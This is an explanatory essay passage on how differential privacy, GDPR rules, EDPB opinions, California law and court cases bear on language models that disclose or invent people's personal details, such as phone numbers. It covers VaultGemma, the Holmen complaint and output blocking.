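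Suppose a developer trains a model with ε = 2 on text that includes one record containing a woman's phone number. Without her record, there would have been a 1 in 1,000 chance that her number would appear anywhere in the next million sessions, because a model can produce a number by accident. For example, if 190,000 of those sessions included an invented Spanish mobile number, and the model was equally likely to pick any of the 190 million possibilities, any given number would have about that chance of appearing.

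With her record included, the chance is at most e<sup>2</sup> × 0.001 (about 7.4 in 1,000) plus δ. This limit applies to all one million sessions together. The true chance could be barely above 1 in 1,000.

The set *S* can describe any outcome, so the developer can also limit the chance of a large audience. If there would be a one in a million chance without her record that 20 or more strangers receive the number, the chance with her record is at most about 7.4 in a million, plus δ. The same guarantee applies to any other audience size, such as 16 or 500. The expected audience is also limited to at most about 7.4 times what it would have been without her record, plus δ multiplied by the number of sessions.

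The guarantee compares the probability of an outcome with and without the woman's record, and both probabilities can rise with use. Over a billion similar sessions, her number has about a 63 percent chance of coming up by accident, without her record. The chance that it never comes up is then 37 percent without her record and could be as low as 5 percent with it. Epsilon is still 2, but her number will probably reach somebody whether or not her record is included.

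The post-processing guarantee also doesn't cover training again on the same text. Five versions of a model, each trained with ε = 2 on the same record, have a combined ε of up to 10. The same applies if five companies copy the same page and each train one model with ε = 2. Each company could truthfully report an ε of 2, but the guarantee against someone who used all five chatbots would be only ε = 10.

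### When only the answers are private

A company that never releases its model's weights might choose to protect only the model's answers. *Privacy-preserving Prediction* (Dwork and Feldman, 2018) analyses this approach. In its simplest method, the developer splits the data into separate parts and trains an ordinary model on each. The models vote on every answer, and the system adds randomness to the vote. A person whose record is in only one part can affect only one model's vote.

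But each new answer draws on the data again, so the privacy losses add up, which is called composition. According to *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (2022), tracking composition matters because the greatest risk is an attacker who combines several pieces of information, from the same source or different ones. Of the four approaches to thresholds, only differential privacy comes with rules for adding up these losses.

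Under basic composition, *k* answers that are each (ε, δ)-private are together (*k*ε, *k*δ)-private, as *The Complexity of Computing the Optimal Composition of Differential Privacy* (2015) sets out. Advanced composition gives a smaller total in exchange for a slightly larger δ. If the extra allowance is δ′, the total is

ε√(2*k* ln(1/δ′)) + *k*ε(e<sup>ε</sup> − 1)

The first term grows with the square root of the number of answers, because random losses partly cancel. The second grows in proportion to the number of answers but is tiny when ε is small. The table uses an extra allowance of one in a million.

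| Answers | ε per answer | Total ε, basic composition | Total ε, improved composition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 100 | about 6.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 10,000 | about 153 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | about 83.5 |
| 100 | 2 | 200 | 199.6 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The first two rows use the advanced formula. The others use the best total that any general rule can give, which Zhang (2026) calculates in *From One Query to Many*, a survey of private systems that answer from documents. Zhang notes that the advanced formula doesn't help once ε per answer reaches about 0.69, and the surveyed systems usually report values between 1 and 10 per answer. At those values, a hundred answers can leave no meaningful guarantee.

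To keep the total privacy loss at 2 over a million answers, a company could allow only about 0.00035 per answer, even with advanced composition. The noise needed for that would obscure most useful answers. *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy* (2026) tested differentially private voting on classification tasks with 100,000 to a million questions and found that accuracy fell to the level of random guessing as the number of questions grew.

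### Whether to count separate users as one

Composition assumes that one observer sees every answer. This may seem far too pessimistic for a chatbot, whose users are mostly strangers who see only their own answers.

*DProvDB* (Zhang and He, 2023) describes a database system that counts privacy loss separately for each analyst. If the analysts pool their answers, the combined ε lies between the largest individual ε and the sum of them all. For a million users with an ε of 0.01 each, that range is 0.01 to 10,000. Zhang and He reached the lower end by making one noisy summary of the data and then adding further noise for each analyst. Because that extra noise is post-processing, all the analysts together can learn no more than the summary contains. But the system answers statistical questions, and Zhang and He assumed that the law forbids analysts to share their answers. Chatbot users have no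 such duty and can post screenshots of their conversations.

Whether users pool their answers matters less for repetition than it seems. The expected audience is the sum of each session's chance of disclosure, which is the same whether or not the recipients ever meet. If strangers choose their questions independently and each answer has ε = 2, each session's chance of disclosure is at most 7.4 times what it would have been without the record, plus δ. Adding up the sessions, with no need for composition, the expected audience is at most 7.4 times as large, plus δ multiplied by the number of sessions.

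But the δ term can be large. Several systems in Zhang's survey allow a δ of one in 10,000 per answer. Over a million sessions, that would permit an expected audience of 100 even if ε were zero.

An average also reveals little about how the disclosures are distributed. A system with a one in 10,000 chance of giving the number to all million users, and otherwise to nobody, would satisfy the same δ for each answer. To limit the chance of such a mass disclosure, a company has to account for all the answers together. The same applies to a stalker who uses many accounts, because they can combine the answers.

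### VaultGemma

In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, an open model with one billion parameters that it had trained with differential privacy from the start. Google used the same 13 trillion tokens as for Gemma 2, one of its ordinary open models. According to the technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), the guarantee has an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10<sup>−10</sup>. Over a million sessions, a δ that small adds only about 0.0001 to the limit on the expected audience.

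Google trained the model on 2,048 of its own AI chips, using 100,000 updates, each based on a batch of about 518,000 text sequences. Private training needs such large batches to keep the noise small compared with what the model learns from the text.

The developers ran the standard memorization test on about a million training passages, prompting VaultGemma with the 50-token opening of each and checking whether it produced the 50-token ending. They found no exact or near copies, whereas all the ordinary Gemma models had copied some passages. This is good evidence that VaultGemma does not reproduce its training text. It is weaker evidence that the model has not memorized phone numbers, because a model could produce nine digits correctly without reproducing 50 tokens.

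The privacy protection greatly reduced the model's quality. VaultGemma answered 11 percent of questions correctly on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test. Google's ordinary model of the same size, Gemma 3 1B, scored about 40 percent, and GPT-2, from 2019, scored 6 percent. In *VaultGemma*, Google's blog post announcing the release, Sinha and McKenna (2025) put the model about five years behind ordinary ones.

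No developer appears to have released a larger model pretrained with differential privacy since VaultGemma. In a June 2026 conference talk, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, Sinha (2026) still presented VaultGemma as proof that differential privacy works at production scale. Companies' main chatbots run on models far larger than VaultGemma.

### Facts that appear in more than one record

VaultGemma's guarantee protects one sequence of 1,024 tokens, roughly 800 words. Sinha and McKenna explain that if a private fact appears in only one sequence, the model's answers will be statistically similar to those of a model that never saw it. If many sequences contain the fact, the model will generally be able to provide it.

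If a fact appears in *k* records, its ε is up to *k* times as large. This rule is called group privacy. The limits below are for the woman whose number would have had a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing if the training text had not included it.

| Sequences containing the number | Effective ε | Highest chance the guarantee allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.7 percent |
| 2 | 4 | 5.5 percent |
| 3 | 6 | 40 percent |
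| 4 | 8 | over 99.9 percent |

Once a text appears four times, the guarantee no longer rules out anything of interest, because it treats each copy as a separate record. An old advertisement can easily appear on four websites, and Google's sampling could include one document up to seven times, although fewer than three was typical. A long medical file spans several sequences even if it appears only once.

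These are worst-case limits that hold for any private procedure, and real models may disclose much less. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, trained copies of GPT-2 on invented facts about fictional places. Without noise, a pretrained copy could recall a fact that appeared once per pass over 15 passes through the data. With an ε of 13 or less, it learned none of the facts, even those that appeared 60 times per pass. The experiment was small, and Google's much larger batches make repeated facts easier to learn. Still, the experiment shows that a fact can lose its formal protection long before a model can repeat it.

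Google could protect a larger unit, such as everything one person wrote. Sinha and McKenna recommend this where developers know who wrote which text, but developers usually don't know this for text from the open web. Using a larger unit would also protect the writer, who may not be the person the text is about.

*What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown, Lee and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with the example of Alice, who tells her friend Bob that she is getting a divorce. Bob then discusses it with Charlie. Removing everything Alice wrote would leave Bob's messages, which reveal the same secret. The same problem arises with the man who asks a chatbot how to support his sister through an illness. If her husband and a friend ask too, three people's records contain her diagnosis, and she may have written none of them.

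Group privacy gives such a secret less protection as more people discuss it. Brown and colleagues object that a secret does not necessarily become less sensitive when more people share it. More than 300 journalists confidentially discussed the Panama Papers, a leak of financial documents, for over a year before publishing anything. A guarantee that covered each secret would solve this, but the developer would have to know where every secret appears in the training text, which is what differential privacy was meant to make unnecessary.

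A fact found in hundreds of places is often public already, like a senator's office number, but it can also be a private number that hundreds of websites have copied from one faulty directory. Differentially private training can't distinguish the two.

### Numbers that come from somewhere else

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can change a model's output, but it doesn't prevent disclosures that depend on no particular record. A model trained with differential privacy can still learn the format of a company's email addresses and infer an unlisted employee's address. Leaving out any one record would make little difference, so the guarantee holds even though people can now email the employee.

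If Hernández-Orallo is right that chatbots generated Fernando's number without having seen it, private training would have met its guarantee without preventing the calls to his phone. It might even have made such errors more common. Ramesh and colleagues asked VaultGemma and ordinary models to write encyclopedia articles and checked the claims in them. On AI topics, 43 percent of VaultGemma's claims were supported, compared with 52 percent for the ordinary model of the same size. On science topics, the figures were 40 and 50 percent.

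They suggest that the noise spreads probability over more next words, including wrong ones. That could help Fernando if a private model scattered its wrong phone numbers evenly, because each would probably reach a different person. But in another of their experiments, privately fine-tuned models tended to repeat the same false statements, so one person could still get most of the calls.

Private weights do not prevent leaks through web search. Developers can try to make retrieval private too, and Zhang describes ways to do it. A system can add noise to each answer, but the privacy losses accumulate across answers. It can instead create a private artificial version of the documents once and search only that. The privacy guarantee then covers any number of questions, but details missing from the artificial version are lost.

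Another method gives each document a privacy budget and stops using the document when the budget runs out. This roughly caps how many answers one document can influence. In *Private-RAG* (2025), this method answered 100 questions with a total ε of 10 and did better than a model without retrieval. But an ε of 10 is a weak privacy guarantee, and a chatbot that stopped using a pharmacy's website after a few questions would be useless for finding pharmacies.

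A chatbot that shows its sources can't offer a useful differential privacy guarantee for the pages it displays, although showing them is good practice for accuracy. Zhang argues that if a document is missing, the chance of displaying it is zero, and e<sup>ε</sup> times zero is still zero, so the chance of displaying it when it is present can be at most δ.

### Who chooses epsilon

Differential privacy can limit the chance that a fact reaches 20 people, but it does not determine what chance is acceptable. Benthall and Cummings report that early theoretical work suggested an ε of 0.1 or 0.01, while practitioners now tend to choose between 1 and 8. At an ε of 8, a fact in a single record has as little formal protection as a fact that appears in four of VaultGemma's training records.

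They argue that contextual integrity could guide the choice of ε. They propose adding a sixth parameter, a "transmission property", to describe technical facts about a flow, such as its ε value. Census tables could then be appropriate at one ε and a violation at another. They don't say which values suit which settings, and acknowledge that social expectations have not settled, partly because many people don't understand how differential privacy works.

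*PIMENTO* (2026) combines the two theories in a system for querying text. It turns written norms into database views that determine what information may flow, then uses differential privacy to limit how much the permitted answers reveal. The same order makes sense for chatbots, because a norm can forbid giving a private individual's address to a stranger, whereas differential privacy can only make an answer that depends on one record less likely.

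A regulator concerned with publicity could choose an acceptable risk and calculate ε from it. Suppose it decided that including one person's record should never raise the chance of 20 strangers receiving a fact above one in 10,000. Ignoring δ, if the chance without the record is one in a million, e<sup>ε</sup> can be at most 100, so ε can be at most about 4.6. The regulator would still have to defend the one-in-10,000 limit, estimate how often the model would produce the fact without the record, and choose a stricter limit for facts that appear in several records.

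It would also need to check the company's claim. *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (Rossi, Marek and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that doesn't require retraining the model. Training text contains many random strings, such as the codes that programmers use to identify files. An auditor can generate new strings in the same format and check whether the model assigns higher probability to the ones from the training text. If it does so too often, the true ε must be higher than the company says. Passing the test proves less, since a better test might have detected more.

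A model trained without differential privacy has no finite ε, but it may never give out a particular person's number, so the missing guarantee does not prove that anyone received private information. After *TransUnion*, a plaintiff in US federal court could not recover damages just because a company had trained without differential privacy. The guarantee is more useful before release, when a company can still decide how strongly to limit each record's influence.

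## Data protection law: duties that begin before publicity

European data protection law also puts duties on a company before its chatbot has any audience. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018, covers any information relating to an identifiable person. It regulates almost everything a company can do with that information, which it calls "processing". KC and colleagues classify extracting someone's details from a model as a disclosure, which is one kind of processing and needs a legal basis. Disclosure to one person is enough, as in defamation, but the information need not be false, secret or offensive.

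AI companies often rely on the legal basis of legitimate interests, which has a three-step test. The company must have a lawful and real interest, the processing must be necessary for it, and the rights of the people concerned must not outweigh it. Helping customers reach a pharmacy is a legitimate interest. Giving them Fernando's number doesn't help them do that, so the disclosure seems to fail the second step.

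Companies must also keep personal data accurate and take reasonable steps to correct or erase errors. The false link between Fernando's number and a pharmacy would weaken his case under the American privacy tort, but under the GDPR it is a reason to complain. One wrong answer is enough for him to ask a company what data it holds about him, demand correction or erasure, and object to processing based on legitimate interests.

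People can also sue for compensation. In a 2023 case about the Austrian postal service, the European Court of Justice held that claimants must prove they suffered damage, but the damage need not be serious. Under that rule, Lakeville's employees would have had to show that the fax harmed them, regardless of how many managers received it.

### Where the GDPR does consider the audience

The size of the audience still matters under a few data protection rules. One requires companies to design their services so that, by default, they do not make personal data accessible to "an indefinite number" of people without the individual's intervention. The usual example is a social network that makes profiles public unless users change a setting. The rule resembles the majority's test in *Yath* because it concerns who could get the data, regardless of who did. A public chatbot that gives a private address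 to anyone who asks seems to break the rule the first time it gives out the address.

The GDPR also exempts what individuals do for purely personal or household purposes. A user who looks up a neighbour and tells a spouse will usually be exempt, but the company that supplied the answer will not. In *Lindqvist* (2003), the European Court of Justice refused that exemption to a Swedish church volunteer who had written about her colleagues, including one's injured foot, on a web page that anyone could read. A user who posts a chatbot's answer on an open forum could similarly lose the exemption.

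### When a model counts as anonymous

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information, so if a trained model were anonymous, a company could keep and share it without regard to the people in the training text. In 2024 the Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, when a model counts as anonymous. The board replied that December in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects*.

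The EDPB reasoned that personal data from the training text may remain "absorbed" in a model's weights even though the weights look nothing like the text. A model is therefore anonymous only if two likelihoods are both insignificant for every person whose data went into it:

- that someone could extract the person's data directly from the model;
- that someone could obtain the data by asking the model questions, whether or not they meant to.

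When regulators assess whether a model is anonymous, they must consider all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify people, given the cost, the time and the available technology. A model designed to answer questions about particular people from its training data can never be anonymous.

The phrase "intentionally or not" means the test also covers ordinary users who only wanted a shop's number. The test applies separately to each person whose data is at issue, so a low average does not help a company whose model readily repeats facts about a few people.

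The EDPB gave no figure for "insignificant" and did not say whether the likelihood of personal data coming out should be judged for one question or for all of them together. This matters because a fact that one user is very unlikely to see may be almost certain to come out once 100,000 people have asked. The board did accept that a public model, open to an unknown number of people using unknown methods, may need a different level of testing from one that only a company's employees can reach. This suggests that regulators should consider everyone who might ask. If so, few companies could show that a large public chatbot's model is anonymous.

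The burden of proof also falls on the company, which must document its claim that a model is anonymous. A regulator that cannot confirm the claim may find the company in breach of its duty to demonstrate compliance. Passing tests against known attacks shows only that a model resists those attacks. The EDPB lists differential privacy among the techniques that support a claim of anonymity, so Google would have a better case for VaultGemma than for its ordinary models.

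The test concerns only people whose data were in the training text. If Fernando's number was not in that text and Gemini produced it by chance, the weights could be anonymous with respect to him. But the answer would contain an identifiable man's number, so the GDPR's accuracy rules would probably still apply to it.

### Hamburg's view that models store no personal data

Five months before the EDPB's opinion, the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information, a German state regulator, had reached the opposite conclusion. Its paper *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) argued that language models store no personal data.

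The commissioner's main argument is that a model breaks names into tokens, and its weights record only how those tokens tend to follow one another. "Mia Müller", for example, becomes fragments such as "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". A fragment like "ller" doesn't point to anyone, whereas the personal data in the European court's earlier cases included IP addresses and vehicle identification numbers, which point to a particular person or to something that person owns.

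This argument would also exclude ordinary text files. A text file is a series of numbers standing for letters, and no letter refers to anyone, but a file containing Mia Müller's address still contains personal data. The classification should depend on whether the sequence can be recovered. The commissioner correctly replies that, unlike an encrypted file, a model has no key that can restore its whole training text, but a woman whose address can be recovered is no better protected because the rest of the text is lost.

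The commissioner's second argument is that extracting training data takes expertise and time, and that checking the result takes a copy of the training text, which outsiders rarely have. Such an attack might also be illegal in Germany. Researchers recovered most phone numbers at near-zero rates, which gives this argument some support. But an ordinary user can check a phone number without the training text, by dialling it.

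The disagreement has a limited effect on a person in Fernando's position because, even in the commissioner's view, a chatbot's answers must comply with the GDPR, and people can demand access to the personal data in them, as well as correction and erasure. The two regulators differ over the model itself. The commissioner holds that unlawful training does not make it unlawful to use the finished model. The EDPB would let regulators order a company to erase the unlawful part of its dataset or, where that is impossible and the measure is proportionate, the whole dataset or the model. A company that uses another developer's model should check that the developer did not train it unlawfully.

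The Swiss law firm VISCHER takes a middle position in *Language models with and without personal data*. It argues that a model contains only the few personal data that it memorized because they occurred often, and that a prompt is needed to retrieve them. Whether anyone is reasonably likely to enter such a prompt depends on the application. On this view, the same weights could hold personal data in a public chatbot and none in a program that only corrects spelling.

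Germany's federal data protection commissioner (BfDI) later used the EDPB's position that models may contain personal data as background for its *Consultation on the data protection-compliant handling of personal data in AI models* (2025).

### California's answer

California's Assembly Bill 1008, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 28 September 2024, amends the California Consumer Privacy Act to provide that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including AI systems "capable of outputting personal information". EPIC's *California Legislative Session Roundup* gives the law's effective date as 1 January 2025.

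An earlier draft, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed, had named the model weights of neural networks. As Francis, Do and Gray explain in *Do LLMs Contain Personal Information?*, the change from weights to systems left the central question open, because a system also includes the filters and software around the model. The legislature's analysts suggested that a company could honour a deletion request by filtering what goes in and out, leaving the person's information out of the training data, training the model further, or altering its weights directly. A company that chose filtering could leave the number in the weights.

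Industry groups had asked Newsom to veto the bill, calling its clause on AI systems "inaccurate and misleading" in a coalition letter published by the trade association CCIA (2024). The bill's author, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, was unimpressed by the Hamburg paper. According to Bloomberg Tax's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach*, she told reporters it was "fascinating" that anyone would deny that models store private data.

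The California Act is weaker than the GDPR in two ways for people whose details a company scraped. First, "publicly available" information, as the Act defines it, does not count as personal information, according to a memo from the state's privacy agency (CPPA, 2024). The Senate committee's version of the bill would have stopped companies from using that exemption for data they had scraped in bulk from websites. Second, the right to delete applies to information that a business collected from the consumer, and an AI company that scraped a phone number from an old directory did not collect it from the subscriber.

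### What the Digital Omnibus has changed

By early December 2026, the EU had not changed the GDPR's rules on AI. The European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus package in November 2025. According to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), the part postponing deadlines in the AI Act, the EU's separate law on AI systems, has been in force since July. The part that would amend the GDPR is still a proposal. The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October, and the European Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027. The two must then agree on a text with the Commission.

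The Commission had wanted to narrow the definition of personal data so that information that could identify someone would not always qualify. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states refused. Under the narrower definition, Google might have argued that a mobile number it held was not personal data if the company could not tell whose it was.

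The member states want a new Article 88 bis, which would confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI models without asking for consent. Many companies already do so, but lawyers dispute whether they may. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that people would keep their right to object. In a statement titled *AI* (2026), the Austrian privacy group noyb called the plan "digital expropriation".

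Article 88 bis would make it harder to challenge a chatbot's training as a whole. It would help a company less against a challenge to a particular wrong answer, such as one that gives Fernando's number as a pharmacy's, because permission to operate a model does not make its answers accurate.

### Whether weights contain a song

Courts are hearing much the same argument in copyright cases about lyrics and photographs. On 11 November 2025, a Munich court ruled for GEMA, a German music rights society, in a case about nine German songs whose lyrics ChatGPT had reproduced in reply to simple requests. The court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of the lyrics, and that OpenAI, rather than its users, was responsible for the answers.

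A week earlier, in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the High Court in London had held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs because the model did not store them. The evidence partly explains the difference. GEMA could point to lyrics reproduced almost word for word, whereas Getty argued that it did not matter whether the finished model kept any copies.

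American courts have not yet decided whether a model can contain a copy of a work. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, predict that courts will find a copy only if the work is straightforward to extract. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, has represented AI companies in such cases, although he had no clients as of July 2026. He and Cooper, a computer scientist at Yale, think this is the most likely result under current law, but they do not think it is good policy. If the weights contain a copy, downloading the model makes another, even if nobody ever asks for the text.

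Lemley and Cooper's predicted test and the EDPB's test both depend on how easily the text can be extracted, but they set very different thresholds. A passage that appears in one answer out of 10,000 is not straightforward to extract. If the chatbot has a billion users, though, a regulator could well decide that the likelihood of someone obtaining the passage is more than insignificant. A model could therefore contain no copy of a directory page for copyright purposes and still hold the personal data of someone listed on it.

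### The Holmen complaint and the Italian fine

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who was not a public figure, asked ChatGPT in 2024 who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder a third, and received a 21-year prison sentence. The story was invented, but it correctly gave the number and sex of his children and his home town. In March 2025 noyb complained on his behalf to Norway's data protection authority, which applies the GDPR even though Norway is outside the EU. The group asked the authority to make OpenAI delete the output and adjust its model, and to fine the company.

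Holmen was the only person known to have received this answer. An American court would not treat that as publication or publicity, but noyb could still complain that OpenAI had processed inaccurate data about him. Holmen feared that somebody else might read the story and believe it.

By the time noyb complained, ChatGPT could search the web and no longer produced the story. noyb argued that the false information might remain inside the model. If the Hamburg commissioner is right, there would be nothing left to erase. The EDPB allows that a model's weights can contain personal data, but a story that a model makes up may have no source in the training text, in which case deleting a document from that text would not remove it.

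Italy's regulator has acted against ChatGPT as a whole. It banned the service in 2023 over privacy concerns, as Duffourc, Gerke and Kollnig recount, and let it return about a month later after OpenAI made changes. In December 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million. Its main findings were that OpenAI had trained on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis, and had not told people enough about it. The regulator did not have to prove that ChatGPT had disclosed a particular fact to anyone.

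OpenAI challenged the fine in a Rome court, which suspended it in March 2025 and annulled it a year later. The GDPR's duties begin early, but enforcement can be slow. Three years passed between the ban and the annulment, whereas Fernando's known messages and calls all came within three months.

### Erasing a fact from a model

Someone who learns that a chatbot is giving out their details can ask the company to erase them. The company can remove the text from its dataset, but that doesn't change a model already trained on it, and methods for making a model "unlearn" a fact are unreliable. But a task force of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) wrote in 2024 that "technical impossibility cannot be invoked to justify non-compliance".

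The additional safeguards that the EDPB suggests include a procedure for reporting that a model has repeated someone's data, with enough detail for the company to reproduce the problem. Because the model's answers vary, the company has to ask the question many times. If it asks only ten times, it could easily miss a rare disclosure and close the complaint as unfounded.

Fernando would also have to ask each company separately. If he asked only Google, ChatGPT could still give out his number.

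### Blocking after a complaint

A company can act faster by blocking an output. Volokh would require this after a complaint about a false statement, and in The Volokh Conspiracy he extends the idea in principle to private facts that a model happens to get right.

Blocking works well for phone numbers because a simple program can check every answer for nine particular digits. It would stop the number whether the model had recalled or invented it, so nobody would have to settle where Fernando's came from. The effect on other users is small, although the block should lapse if the phone company gives the number to somebody else.

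The weakness is that someone has to complain first. If a third of the people who receive Fernando's number use it, he will hear from the first of them after about three disclosures on average. But a woman whose diagnosis reaches her neighbours may never hear from any of them, and without a complaint the chatbot can keep disclosing it.

### The names ChatGPT would not write

Blocking a name causes much more unintended harm. In late November 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT stopped with an error message whenever it was about to write "David Mayer". OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake, and restored it within days. Users found that ChatGPT also refused to write several other names, including those of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor it had falsely described as guilty in a bribery scandal, and Jonathan Turley, an American law professor it had falsely accused of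 sexual harassment.

A filter on a name affects everyone who shares it. A teacher with a David Mayer in the class could not get ChatGPT to sort the register, and anybody could stop ChatGPT from summarising a web page by hiding the name in it. The filter also suppresses true and useful information about the person it protects. OpenAI had faced this problem earlier that year, when a public figure complained that ChatGPT kept getting their date of birth wrong. OpenAI replied that it could not block the date without blocking everything else about that person.

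A name filter would not have helped Fernando, because the answers that gave out his number never mentioned him. A company also has to keep someone's details to filter them, as Francis and colleagues point out, so people have to give it the facts they want it to forget.

### A remedy that counts

None of these remedies depends on how many people have already received a fact. A company can block Fernando's number after one complaint, whether eight people or eight thousand have seen it.

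Regulators consider scale mostly as a total across people. The EDPB tells them to weigh the total volume of data, the volume about each person and the number of people affected. The GDPR's rules on fines also refer to the number of people affected and the damage they suffered. A regulator could therefore treat 50,000 disclosures, each about a different person, as one serious failure. Repeating the same fact about one person matters only indirectly, through the damage it does.

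Only the company can see all the sessions, so only it could count the disclosures about one person. This looks feasible for phone numbers. A real pharmacy's number should appear in answers about that pharmacy, but Fernando's was given for a pharmacy, a mango seller and a car wash. A program could detect that one mobile number had been given for several unrelated businesses and block it before its owner complained, perhaps after the third answer.

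Keeping such a count is itself processing of personal data, so the company would need a legal basis and a limit on how long it keeps the record. It could store each number in scrambled form, using a secret key. If it scrambled the numbers without a key, a computer could recover them in seconds by scrambling all 190 million possible Spanish mobile numbers and comparing the results. The method also works only for facts with a fixed format. A diagnosis can be worded in many ways, and a program that searched every answer for illnesses would have to build the kind of record about people that data protection law exists to restrict.
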